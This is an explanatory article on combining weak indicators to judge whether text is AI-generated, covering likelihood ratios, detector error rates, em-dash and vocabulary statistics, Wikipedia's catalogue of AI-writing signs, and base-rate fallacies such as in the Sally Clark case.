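# Combining weak indicators to judge whether text or an account is AI-generated

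## The question and the basic terms

People who need to know whether an AI wrote a text, or whether software runs an online account, seldom have direct proof. Most text carries no record of how it was produced. Teachers, editors, conference organisers and moderators therefore rely on indicators, observable features that are more common in AI-generated material than in human material, or the reverse. Examples include word choice, punctuation, the score from a detection program and the hours at which an account posts. A single indicator is usually weak, and people tend to combine several by instinct. Forensic science has a more careful procedure based on the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another.

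In autumn 2024 a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York handed in an essay for a world civilisation course. Turnitin, a program that universities use to check student work, gave it an AI score of 100%, and the professor gave it a zero, according to the law firm LCW's *Court rules that university must expunge record for student* (2026). The student's accusers also thought the essay "too advanced" for a first-year, Newsday reported. Both signs had another possible explanation. The student belonged to a programme for students with autism and related disorders that had tutored him on the essay, and he said that the tutoring and his disabilities had influenced its style.

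Other common indicators have the same weakness. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch lists habits that can make a detector more likely to label text as AI-generated, including the word "delve", frequent em dashes and ideas in groups of three. Many people wrote that way before chatbots existed. In *Reflective Practice*, Muhlbauer describes a student at LaGuardia, a college in New York City, who came under suspicion because the student's prose was cleaner than their speech. The student had revised the paper with Grammarly, a program that corrects and rephrases sentences, and offered the version history as proof.

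### What "came from an AI" can mean

The professor at Adelphi also named Grammarly in his accusation. The term "AI use" covers both accepting a program's corrections and having a chatbot write the essay, though these are different acts. A text is fully generated if a model wrote every sentence in response to a person's request. It is AI-edited if a person drafted it and an AI then changed it, with anything from light polishing to full rewriting. In AI-assisted research, the model finds sources or explains the topic, and the person does the writing. For an account, the question is whether software runs it, because software can post sentences a person wrote, and a person can paste chatbot text into an account by hand.

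Real cases mix these. In a June 2026 study described by NPR, researchers tested detectors on 160 academic papers in four groups, one of which held AI material that a person had rewritten. In *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), the linguist George Mikros reports a proposal by Cheng and colleagues to replace the yes-or-no label with estimates of the model's role (main author, editor or paraphraser) and the extent of its involvement on a continuous scale.

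Anyone weighing the evidence has to decide first which of these situations is at issue, because the same feature can be good evidence on one question and nearly worthless on another. Suppose, with invented figures, that grammar is faultless in 90% of fully generated essays, 30% of essays by unaided first-year students, and 85% of essays that students wrote themselves and then ran through Grammarly. If the choice is between a chatbot and an unaided student, faultless grammar is three times as probable if the chatbot wrote the essay. Against a student who used Grammarly, it is only about 1.06 times as probable, so it is almost no help in deciding. The two explanations being compared are called the hypothesis pair, and every number that follows depends on them.

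The rule that applies to the writer helps determine which two hypotheses to compare. An exam at the University of Minnesota in August 2024 allowed class materials but prohibited any AI tool, so AI-assisted research would have broken the rule just as a generated answer would. A journal that permits AI polishing needs a much narrower hypothesis. The university expelled a doctoral student for alleged AI use on the exam, and a state appeals court upheld the expulsion in February 2026. Laura Brown's *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (2026) reports that the hearing panel cited irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses and inconsistent testimony, and trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing. It did not rely on detector evidence.

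The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), which applies in England and Wales, distinguishes questions about the source of a trace, what a person did, and whether that person committed an offence. For an essay, "a chatbot produced these sentences" is a claim about source, "the student submitted a chatbot's answer" is about activity, and "the student cheated" is about an offence. Evidence from wording bears most directly on the source. Concluding that the student cheated requires further facts, such as what the rules allowed and who had access to the file.

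### What a detector computes

A detector is a program that computes a score for a text, meant to be higher for AI-generated text than for human text. Many detectors measure how predictable the text is to a language model, according to Callison-Burch. *SPADE* (2026) describes a more elaborate detector that uses two artificial prompts, one standing for AI text and one for human text, trained on a collection that includes the output of nine families of language models. The detector measures how improbable the text is to a language model after each prompt, subtracts the figure for the AI prompt from the figure for the human prompt, and classifies the text as AI-generated if the difference exceeds a threshold.

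Users may see the raw score, a percentage or only the label. Percentages are easy to misread because, depending on the tool, 100% can mean the share of the text classed as AI-written or the tool's confidence in its label. Neither is the probability that an AI wrote the text, which depends on more than the text itself. In late 2022 the science blogger Janelle Shane ran excerpts from her own 2019 book through a detector, and it returned 98.7% confidence that a passage was machine-generated. A possible reason, according to Callison-Burch, is that text from a model's training data also looks unusually predictable to the model.

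Two rates measure how well a detector sorts texts of known origin. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of AI texts that it flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags. In the June 2026 study, the detector Pangram recognised AI use in 37 of the 40 papers that combined human and AI writing and in 37 of the 40 that a person had rewritten from AI material, a TPR of 92.5% for each group.

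To measure an FPR, testers need a reference population, a set of texts that people are known to have written without AI. An FPR measured on one group of writers can be badly wrong for another. Mikros cites a 2023 test of seven detectors in which one tool flagged nearly 98% of English-test essays by Chinese students, while the detectors rarely misjudged texts by native speakers. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, because the detector flags fewer human texts but also misses more AI text.

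### Bayes' rule in odds form

TPR and FPR both start from the true origin of a text and give the probability of a flag. A teacher or editor has the reverse problem: the flag is there, and the origin is unknown. Bayes' rule connects the two. Write H₁ for "an AI wrote this essay", H₂ for "the student wrote it" and E for the evidence, and read the vertical bar as "given". The rule for each hypothesis is:

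P(H₁ | E) = P(E | H₁) × P(H₁) / P(E)

P(H₂ | E) = P(E | H₂) × P(H₂) / P(E)

Dividing the upper line by the lower removes P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, which is usually the hardest term to estimate:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = P(H₁) / P(H₂) × P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds on the two hypotheses after considering the evidence. The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, the odds before considering it. The second ratio on the right is the likelihood ratio (LR). So posterior odds = prior odds × LR.

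If a chatbot wrote 20 of 100 essays and students wrote the other 80, the prior odds that an essay is the chatbot's are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. If a detector flags 15 of the chatbot essays and 4 of the student essays, its TPR is 75% and its FPR is 5%. A flag is the evidence, and its LR is 75% divided by 5%, which is 15. Multiplying 1/4 by 15 gives posterior odds of 15 to 4. This matches the count of flagged essays, 15 by the chatbot and 4 by students, so a flagged essay has a probability of 15/19, or about 79%, of being the chatbot's.

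An LR above 1 supports H₁, an LR below 1 supports H₂, and an LR of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) describes the numerator as similarity and the denominator as typicality. People who judge by eye often consider only similarity. At Minnesota, a faculty member put the exam questions to an AI program and saw that its answers were comparable to the student's. The strength of this evidence depends on how closely other students' answers, written from the same class materials, would also have resembled the program's.

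The odds form compares only the hypotheses it is given. If a tutor reshaped the Adelphi essay and neither H₁ nor H₂ allows for that, the calculation will still produce an answer, but a misleading one. Alan Turing gave this warning in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), a Second World War paper that became public only after it was declassified. After calculating odds of about 60 to 1 that a cipher followed a certain rule, he called the argument "to some extent fallacious" because it had considered only two possibilities.

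Not every number called a "likelihood ratio" belongs in the formula. *SPADE* calls its score a log-likelihood ratio, but the score comes from a language model's probabilities after two trained prompts, not from measured frequencies among real essays. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (Barlow, Nini and Manino, 2026) explains that scores of this type may rank pieces of evidence in the right order while their size has no dependable meaning. Analysts usually correct this by calibration, which adjusts scores against cases with known answers.

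### Weight of evidence

Multiplying many ratios is awkward, so we add their logarithms instead. The base-10 logarithm of the LR is called the weight of evidence. An LR of 10 has a weight of 1, an LR of 100 has 2, an LR of 1 has 0, and an LR of 1/10 has −1. The flag in the worked example, with an LR of 15, has a weight of about 1.18.

Turing's codebreakers worked this way at Bletchley Park. I. J. Good, Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, recalls in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* (1979) that they entered the weights on sheets printed in Banbury, so Turing named the unit a "ban" and a tenth of it a "deciban". Good thought a deciban, an LR of about 5/4, was roughly the smallest change in evidence that a person can sense. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had already written of "weight of evidence" in 1878, and Bayesian Spectacles' *Did Alan Turing Invent the Bayes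 factor?* traces likelihood ratios to Johann Lambert in 1760 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1777.

Weights add when the indicators are conditionally independent, meaning that anyone who knew the true origin of the text would learn nothing about one indicator from the other. For two indicators with ratios LR₁ and LR₂:

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H), under H₁ and under H₂

so LR = LR₁ × LR₂, and log₁₀ LR = log₁₀ LR₁ + log₁₀ LR₂

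Turing illustrated the sum with a man who may have died of heart failure. The man died in bed, his father had died of heart failure, and his bedroom was on the ground floor. Using made-up statistics, Turing scored these facts at 4.3, 3.8 and 10 decibans, a total of 18.1. He put the prior odds at 1 to 4, or −6 decibans, which brought the total to 12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure.

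Good stresses in *Weight of Evidence*, a later survey, that the pieces of evidence must be independent both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. The Adelphi indicators may well not meet this condition. Polished prose could have caused both the impression that the essay was too advanced and the detector's score, in which case adding the two weights would count the polish twice.

### Who supplies which number

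Forensic science adopted the LR in large part because Bayes' rule separates what an expert can measure from what a court must judge. The examiner studies the evidence and reports how much more probable it is under one hypothesis than under the other. The judge, jury or panel sets the prior odds from everything else in the case, since laboratory work cannot settle them. Good pointed out that a prior is hard to set, because a suspect regarded as a random person in the world has a far smaller initial probability of guilt than one who lives in the village where the crime took place.

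The regulator's guidance relies on the same separation. It tells experts to state that strong support for a proposition does not make it more likely to be true than its rival, since the wider judgement "falls to the trier of fact", and it identifies confusing the two as the prosecutor's fallacy. In the essay example, a panel that began at odds of 1 to 99 would finish at 15 to 99 after applying the same LR of 15, still well below even. An examiner who built a prior into the report without saying so would also risk having it counted twice if the panel weighed the same background facts itself.

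The approach has spread beyond Britain. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) describes an effort to bring it into nearly sixty European laboratories. The institute had used it in all its own work since 2010, usually stating the strength of the evidence in words. ISO's *Forensic sciences* (2025), an international standard on interpretation, covers all forensic disciplines and applies to opinions based on human judgement or on a statistical model.

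Barlow and colleagues describe the framework as firmly established for DNA but "comparatively nascent" for comparing texts. Forensic linguists, who give evidence on disputed authorship, now have to deal with AI text as well. Their work has assumed that each person has a fairly stable and distinctive way of writing, but language models let writers disguise their own style or imitate someone else's. A lawyer can also suggest that a chatbot produced or altered a document that the prosecution attributes to the defendant. Mikros recommends that analysts treat AI involvement as a competing hypothesis even when the question is which person wrote a text, and that they report the degree of that involvement and how uncertain their estimate is.

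## What a single indicator is worth

To calculate an indicator's likelihood ratio, an analyst needs a collection of AI-generated texts and a reference collection of human-written ones. The ratio is the share of AI texts that show the indicator divided by the share of human texts that show it. Getting the two collections is harder than calculating the ratio, and published counts are hard to find for many of the signs that people cite online.

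### Counting a punctuation mark

The em dash, the long dash that sets off a phrase, is one sign with good counts. Czuma (2026), in *em—ergence of the em—dash*, searched 69,632 papers on medRxiv, a server where health researchers post manuscripts before peer review. A paper scored as positive if its Discussion section contained at least one em dash. Of the 32,324 papers that authors posted before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, 1,368 were positive, or 4.23%. In 2025 some authors declared that they had used generative AI to prepare the manuscript, and 32.1% of their papers were positive. On these figures:

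LR = 32.1% / 4.23% ≈ 7.6 (weight of evidence 0.88)

However, 19.9% of the 2025 papers without a declaration also had an em dash. With that group as the reference population:

LR = 32.1% / 19.9% ≈ 1.6 (weight of evidence 0.21)

If the prior odds of AI help are 1 to 4, the first ratio raises the probability to about 66% and the second to only about 29%.

The right denominator would be the rate among people who wrote without AI in 2025, and neither denominator quite matches it. The older papers were certainly written without ChatGPT, but they don't show how people write now. The 2025 group includes authors who used AI without saying so, which probably raises its rate and lowers the LR. Czuma also found 57 papers from 2025 whose authors expressly denied using AI. Of these, 24.6% had an em dash, but with so few papers the true rate could be anywhere between 15% and 37%. The numerator is also uncertain,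 because a program picked out the declarations and only about 80% of those it picked were real. A declaration can also cover anything from light polishing to a whole draft. An analyst should therefore report a range for the LR, and a cautious one would rely more on its lower end.

### Counting a favoured word

The same study counted words in abstracts. "Underscore" appeared in 0.73% of abstracts before ChatGPT and 4.60% afterwards, 6.3 times as often. This is not yet the LR for AI help, because the later abstracts are a mixture of aided and unaided writing. Let p be the share of later abstracts that had AI help and a the rate of "underscore" among them. If unaided authors still use the word at the old rate, then:

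4.60% = p × a + (1 − p) × 0.73%

so a = 0.73% + 3.87% / p

If half of the later abstracts had AI help, about 8.5% of the AI-aided ones contain "underscore" and the likelihood ratio (LR) is about 12. If only a fifth had AI help, the share is about 20% and the LR is about 27, because fewer abstracts must account for the same overall rise in the word's use. The LR is smaller if unaided authors have also started using the word more.

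"Delve" is the more famous word, but it appeared in only about three of the older abstracts (0.01%). The odds ratio between the periods, which for rare words is almost the same as the ratio of the two rates, was 14, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 45. For "groundbreaking", the older rate rounds to zero and the interval runs from 1.5 to 86. Rare words easily produce very large ratios that one or two more papers in the reference population would halve.

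### When the sign is missing

If the presence of a sign supports one hypothesis, its absence must support the other. The LR for absence divides the share of AI texts that lack the sign by the share of human texts that lack it. For the em dash in medRxiv papers, with the older papers as reference, that is:

LR = (1 − 0.321) / (1 − 0.0423) ≈ 0.71 (weight of evidence −0.15)

With the undeclared 2025 papers as reference, the LR for having no em dash is 0.85. This is weak evidence because most of the papers that declared AI help had no em dash either. A missing sign is much stronger evidence when nearly every AI text would have it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of a chatbot's essays end with a summary paragraph and 50% of students' essays do. Finding a summary gives an LR of only 1.9, but finding none gives an LR of 5% / 50%, or 1/10, which favours a student author.

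People who judge by eye tend to count both a sign and its absence as evidence of AI. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 74 high-school and undergraduate students in Vermont about what makes writing seem AI-generated. Some named mistakes, and others named the lack of mistakes. A panel that accepted both signs would find evidence of AI in every text. Either belief can be sensible, but both cannot be true of the same kind of mistake and the same pair of hypotheses, because the shares of texts with and without the mistake must add up to 100% under each hypothesis. The likelihood ratios for the two signs therefore cannot both exceed 1.

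### Wikipedia's catalogue

Wikipedia's volunteers maintain *Signs of AI writing*, a long public list with dated examples from real articles. The October 2026 version covers wording, layout, citations and stray code. Wikipedia's speedy deletion rule lets administrators remove certain pages without the usual discussion, and criterion G15 applies the rule to pages that a language model unambiguously generated. The criterion names only the most objective signs. The rest of the list, which includes promotional language, vague claims of "association" and headings in title case, cannot justify speedy deletion alone, and neither can a high percentage from a detector.

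This line roughly separates signs that people almost never produce from signs that they produce fairly often. Leftover code is the clearest example of the first kind. When ChatGPT fails to convert a citation into ordinary text, it can leave behind internal markup containing the string "oaicite", which the catalogue's editors call an unambiguous indicator. Since February 2025, ChatGPT has also left placeholder codes where external links should be, according to The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing, according to Wikipedia editors*, which describes an earlier version of the guide. Some editors have pasted in the chatbot's remarks to its user, such as "I hope this helps".

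The catalogue gives no rates for these artefacts, so we can only set a lower bound on their LRs. If a search of n texts finds no example, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Suppose a check of 3,000 recent pages that people wrote unaided found no leftover code, and that 2% of AI-written pages contain it. The human rate could be as high as 0.1%, so the LR is at least about 20. A larger search that also found none would raise this bound, but the LR is probably not infinite, because people sometimes quote the code, as the Wikipedia guide does. The absence of the code has an LR of about 0.98, which is almost no evidence.

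The likelihood ratio (LR) of a link depends on which two hypotheses are compared. ChatGPT may add the tag "utm_source=chatgpt.com" to the address of a web page it cites. According to Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing*, the tag is near-definitive proof that someone used ChatGPT, but not that ChatGPT wrote the text, because some editors use AI tools to find citations for existing sentences. As an invented example, suppose the tag appears in 10% of passages that ChatGPT wrote, 12% of passages that people wrote after using ChatGPT to search for sources, and 0.01% of passages by people who did not use it. The tag's LR for ChatGPT authorship is then 1,000 when the alternative is a person who did not use ChatGPT, but about 0.83 when the alternative is a person who used it to search for sources.

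| "ChatGPT wrote the passage" compared with | Rate of the tag under the alternative | LR |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it without ChatGPT | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| A person wrote it and searched with ChatGPT | 12% | 0.83 |
| A person wrote it, and 1 in 20 such people search with ChatGPT | about 0.61% | about 16 |

The last row is usually the realistic one, because an accuser seldom knows how the writer found the sources. Its rate is a weighted average of the other two, 5% × 12% + 95% × 0.01%. The 5% who search with ChatGPT account for nearly all the innocent tags and lower the ratio from 1,000 to about 16. On Wikipedia, an editor can often settle the matter from the page's edit history, which shows whether the sentence was there before the link.

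Curly quotation marks are a weaker sign with the same problem. ChatGPT typically produces them, but so do Microsoft Word and, by default, Apple's operating systems. They may help distinguish chatbot text from text that a person typed into a web form with straight quotes, but they are nearly useless if the person drafted in Word. Gemini and Claude typically use straight quotes, so curly quotes are evidence against text having come from either of them.

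### Writers unlike the reference population

A detector's flag is also an indicator, and its false positive rate is the denominator of its likelihood ratio. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, August 2026) is a much larger study of non-native writing than the 2023 test on Chinese students' essays. It uses 135,389 records from Wordvice, an editing company where Jeong works. Each record pairs a text by a non-native writer of English, usually an academic manuscript or application essay, with the version a professional native-speaking editor returned. The median editor changed an amount of text equal to 17.5% of the original.

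Of these pairs, 104,752 date from 2018 to 2022, so the researchers treated them as human writing and any flag as a false positive. They ran 13 publicly available detectors on them, rescaled each score to 0–1, and flagged every text that scored above 0.5. The false positive rates on the unedited texts ranged from 0.0% to 100.0%. Six detectors flagged more than 88% of these texts, four flagged less than 1%, and three flagged between 16% and 26%.

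Because a true positive rate cannot exceed 100%, the likelihood ratio of a flag cannot exceed 1 divided by the false positive rate. The table applies this limit to five of the detectors.

| Detector | FPR, original text | FPR, edited text | Highest possible LR, original | Highest possible LR, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
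| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% | 6.0 | 13 |

Even if Fast-DetectGPT caught every AI text, its flag on an edited manuscript by one of these writers would have a likelihood ratio of about 3. The same human editing made some detectors flag more manuscripts and others fewer. Another table in the paper gives somewhat different rates for MAGE, 21.9% before editing and 8.9% after, but it also shows a decrease.

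Park and colleagues included no AI-written texts, so their study can give only upper limits for the detectors' LRs. A detector with an FPR near zero may be excellent, or it may hardly ever flag anything. The single cut-off of 0.5 also explains part of the spread, since a detector that flags everything at 0.5 might sort texts well at 0.9. The study included no manuscripts by native speakers, so it does not measure a gap between them and non-native speakers.

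A false positive rate (FPR) measured on one group can mislead when applied to another. If a detector catches 80% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of newspaper articles, its flag has a likelihood ratio (LR) of 80. If it wrongly flags 25% of manuscripts by researchers writing in a second language, the LR for those researchers is 3.2. The reference population should therefore consist of people like the claimed author, writing the same kind of text with the same ordinary help. For a student, earlier essays from the same course are a better reference than a vendor's test set.

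### Signs that age

How often a sign appears in AI text changes as models change. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked 12 models from five companies to write 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, and counted the em dashes per 1,000 words. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 10.62, while GPT-5.4, the company's newest model at the time, averaged 1.43. Two of Meta's Llama models used none. Eight published human essays averaged 3.23, with a range from 0.33 to 17.12. A text full of em dashes may therefore be some evidence for GPT-4.1, but it is evidence against GPT-5.4 and strong evidence against the two Llama models. The rate also depends on the user's instructions. When Freeburg asked for flowing prose without headings, lists or bold type, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 9.09 to 0.19, while GPT-4.1 fell only to 9.10.

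The em dash has already gone from a sign of human writing to a sign of AI writing. Two studies from 2023, by Desaire and colleagues and by Simon and colleagues, found fewer dashes in AI text than in human text, according to *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey of the field. Anyone still using their rates in 2025 would have counted a dash as evidence of a human writer.

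Vocabulary goes out of date as quickly. Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing* sorts overused words by period. "Delve", "tapestry" and "intricate" belong to 2023 and the first half of 2024, and "delve" dropped off sharply in 2025. By mid-2025 the list had shrunk to a few words such as "enhance" and "showcasing". The list for mid-2026 onwards has mostly different words, among them "dependable", "quietly" and "steady", together with shorter sentences and more full stops and commas. According to the page, these boundaries are rough and the words differ from one chatbot to another. The hypothesis therefore has to include the date of the text, and "tapestry" needs separate LRs for an essay from early 2024 and one from late 2026.

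The rate at which humans use a sign also changes. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that "delve", "meticulous" and other words ChatGPT favours became more common in conversational podcasts and academic talks after its release, according to the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*. People were probably saying these words themselves, so the human rate had risen and the LR had fallen. The linguist Tom Juzek, whose students found a similar rise, cautions that ordinary language change could also explain it. Some people may instead be avoiding signs associated with AI. In an experiment by Juzek and Zina Ward, participants generally preferred text with AI buzzwords but tended not to favour passages containing "delve", possibly because the word had become notorious. The journalist Alex Mahadevan,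 who has always used em dashes, told the Reuters Institute that he now has to think about each one in case readers suspect AI. If enough people react like this, the human rate will fall and the sign will become more useful again, even if the models don't change.

### Rates from another genre

A rate that is right for one kind of writing can be badly wrong for another. Czuma (2026), in *the em—dash em—beds in Congress*, counted em dashes in 146,239 press releases from members of the US Congress. From 2021 to 2023, about 13% contained at least one dash with no spaces around it, about three times the 4.23% of pre-ChatGPT medRxiv papers that contained any em dash. An analyst who applied the medRxiv rate to a press release would get an LR for the dash about three times too large. By 2025 the share of releases had reached 24.8%, so a rate from the right genre can still be wrong if it comes from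 the wrong year.

Markdown, a simple code that marks bold text with asterisks and headings with number signs, is a more extreme case. Wikipedia has its own markup, so editors there have little reason to type Markdown, and in October 2026 it was among the most common signs of new AI text on the site. On GitHub, where programmers share code, people write nearly all their documentation in Markdown, so its LR there is close to 1.

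Readers also judge text by the norms of the genre they have in mind. Morgenstern and colleagues compared the student survey with 11,882 cases between October 2024 and September 2026 in which Wikipedia editors tagged a page as AI-generated. The students, who mostly had casual conversation in mind, associated AI with a neutral tone and a lack of opinion. The editors, who write for an encyclopedia, associated it with enthusiasm and promotional language. The study did not test whether either group was right, so it cannot supply an LR. It suggests that both groups were often reacting to writing that did not fit its setting. People also write this way, so a student essay that reads like an advertisement may still be the student's own work.

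### Choosing the sign before reading the text

All of these calculations assume that the analyst chose the sign before looking at the disputed text. A reader who is already suspicious and looks for features will nearly always find some, because there are so many possible ones. Morgenstern and colleagues sorted the reasons that Wikipedia editors gave for their tags into 467 distinct features, 212 of which came up only once.

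Take a checklist of 100 signs. Suppose that each occurs in 10% of AI texts and 5% of human texts, independently of the others, so that each has an LR of 2. A teacher reads an essay, finds three of the signs, and multiplies 2 × 2 × 2 to get an LR of 8 in favour of AI. But a human text shows three or more of the 100 signs about 88% of the time. The teacher has also ignored the 97 signs that were missing, each of which has an LR of 90% / 95%, or about 0.95. With everything on the list included:

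LR = 2³ × (0.90 / 0.95)⁹⁷ ≈ 0.04

The essay is about 24 times as probable if a person wrote it. On this checklist, human texts show five signs on average and AI texts show ten, so three is low. The teacher's mistake was choosing which signs to count based on the essay itself.

Counts for the catalogue itself can go wrong in a similar way. Wikipedia editors add features they notice in suspicious pages to the guide, and other editors then use the guide to decide which pages are suspicious. Three editors placed 70% of the tags Morgenstern and colleagues collected. If an analyst used the tagged pages as the AI collection, the signs in the guide would look very common in AI text, partly because editors had used those signs to choose the pages. The AI collection has to consist of texts known by other means to be AI-generated, for example because the researcher generated them.

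Scientists guard against the problem by registering their plans in advance. Before computing the main results of the medRxiv study, Czuma registered a plan that specified the punctuation mark, the section of the paper and the size of increase that would count as substantial. Two of the eight AI-favoured words on the registered list later turned out not to be in the published source, because the language model that helped compile the list had made an error. Czuma replaced the list with the eight words that ranked highest in that source, and the combined odds ratio fell only slightly, from 4.38 to 4.05. The LRs of 7.6 and 1.6 come from a comparison between papers with and without an AI declaration. That comparison was not in the plan, and Czuma labels it exploratory, which is another reason to treat the two figures as rough.

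A teacher or moderator can do the same on a small scale by writing down the signs, the two hypotheses and the source of the rates before opening the file. If a teacher notices a striking feature only while reading, they can still check for it in work the student wrote under supervision and in later essays that played no part in choosing it.

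## Base rates and the prosecutor's fallacy

A likelihood ratio (LR) has to be combined with the prior odds, and lawyers have often left out the prior. Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, describe an experienced American prosecutor who made this mistake. He reasoned that if the defendant and the perpetrator shared a blood type found in 10% of people, an innocent defendant had a 10% chance of matching, so this defendant was 90% likely to be guilty.

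### Two opposite errors

Let H₁ be guilt, H₂ innocence and E the match. The prosecutor had mistaken P(E | H₂), the probability of a match if the defendant is innocent, for P(H₂ | E), the probability of innocence given the match. Thompson and Schumann named this the prosecutor's fallacy. In their example, every lawyer owns a briefcase and so does one in ten of everyone else. Most briefcase owners are still not lawyers, because other people far outnumber lawyers, so it would be wrong to conclude that a man with a briefcase is 90% likely to be a lawyer. The blood match has an LR of 100% / 10%, or 10. It raises the probability of guilt to 71% if the other evidence put it at 20%, but to only 9% if the other evidence put it at 1%.

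The defence attorney's fallacy leaves the likelihood ratio (LR) out of the odds form of Bayes' rule, whereas the prosecutor's fallacy leaves out the prior odds. In a city of a million people, about 10,000 share a blood type that 1% of people have, so a defence lawyer may argue that a match proves almost nothing. But almost none of those 10,000 people were suspects. The match has an LR of 100 and would raise a 10% prior to 92%. Defence lawyers have also used the prosecutor's fallacy to argue for innocence, according to *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025).

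The wording of the evidence affects which error people make. Thompson and Schumann gave 144 undergraduates a robbery case in which the suspect's hair matched a hair in the robber's ski mask. Half of them read that an innocent suspect had a 2% chance of matching, and 16 of those 72 put the probability of guilt at 98%. The others read that 2% of people would match, about 20,000 in a city of a million, and 3 of them answered 98%. Twelve students in this second group gave the match no weight, compared with 6 in the first. In a second experiment, 73 students read an argument for each fallacy. Fifty accepted the defence's argument, 21 accepted the prosecution's, and 16 rejected both.

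### The Sally Clark case

In November 1999 a jury convicted Sally Clark, a solicitor in England, of murdering her two infant sons. The first had died in December 1996, aged 11 weeks, and the second in January 1998, aged 8 weeks. The medical expert Sir Roy Meadow had told the jury that the chance of two deaths in one family from sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) was about 1 in 73 million. A study of infant deaths had put the SIDS rate at 1 in 8,543 births for families that, like the Clarks, had none of three risk factors, one of which was a smoker in the household. The 1 in 73 million figure is that rate multiplied by itself.

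The Royal Statistical Society (2001) objected that squaring the rate is valid only if SIDS deaths occur independently within a family. Siblings share genes and a home, so a first SIDS death may make a second much more likely. In *Sally Clark Appeal*, an expert statement on the case, the statistician Philip Dawid added that the 1 in 8,543 rate was itself uncertain. By his rough reconstruction, the true rate could be nearly three times as high, which would change 1 in 73 million to about 1 in 9 million even if it were still squared.

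Even a correct figure could have misled people. Some newspapers reported 1 in 73 million as the chance that the deaths were accidental, which is the prosecutor's fallacy. Two murders in one family are also extremely rare. Of 649,489 babies born in England and Wales in 1996, 14 were murdered before their first birthday, and Dawid applied the same squaring to that rate to get 1 in 2.15 billion for two murders. Ruling out cot death because it was so improbable would therefore have meant ruling out murder too.

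The jury needed to compare the two explanations. In Dawid's illustrative figures, double SIDS occurs in 1 family in 5 million and double murder in 1 in 15 million, so the prior odds are 3 to 1 in favour of SIDS. If the probability of the medical signs were 1 in 20 after murder and 1 in 100 after SIDS, their LR would be 5 in favour of murder. The final odds would then be 5 to 3 in favour of murder, a probability of 62.5%. Experts also disagreed about the prior. The philosopher Neven Sesardic, who also took his priors from population statistics, called the advice from the Society or under its auspices "seriously misguided".

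Clark's first appeal failed in 2000. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) urged the government to ensure that only qualified experts present statistics in court. In *R v Clark* (2003), the Court of Appeal explained that it had quashed both convictions mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed test results suggesting that the second boy might have died of an infection. The judges thought the statistics would probably have been a separate ground for quashing them if the lawyers had argued the point fully.

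### What a detector's flag means

Someone commits the prosecutor's fallacy with a detector if they reason that because it flags only 1% of human essays, a flagged essay is 99% likely to be AI-generated. The 1% is only the false positive rate (FPR). The table gives the probability that an AI wrote a flagged essay, for a detector with a true positive rate (TPR) of 90%.

| FPR | LR of a flag | Prior 1% | Prior 10% | Prior 50% |
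|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 15% | 67% | 95% |
| 1% | 90 | 48% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

If an AI wrote 100 of 10,000 essays, a detector with a true positive rate (TPR) of 90% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% flags 90 of the AI essays and 99 of the 9,900 human ones, so slightly more than half of its flags are wrong. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) does the same calculation for a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%. An essay it flags is about 16% likely to be AI-generated if 1% of essays are, and 95% likely if half are.

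The same calculation can also show how accurate a detector must be for a panel to reach a given level of certainty. To be 95% sure that an essay is AI-generated, the panel needs posterior odds of 19 to 1. From a prior of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, that takes a likelihood ratio of 19 × 99, or 1,881. A detector that catches 90% of AI essays would reach that ratio only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one human essay in 2,000.

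### Thousands of essays

A small false positive rate can still produce many wrong flags. Vanderbilt University's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) gives the best-known calculation. Turnitin claimed a rate of 1%, and the university had sent it 75,000 papers in 2022. If the AI detector had been available then, it could have wrongly flagged about 750 of them. Vanderbilt turned the detector off because of this risk, privacy concerns, the lack of detail about how it worked, and evidence that detectors more often flag non-native English writers.

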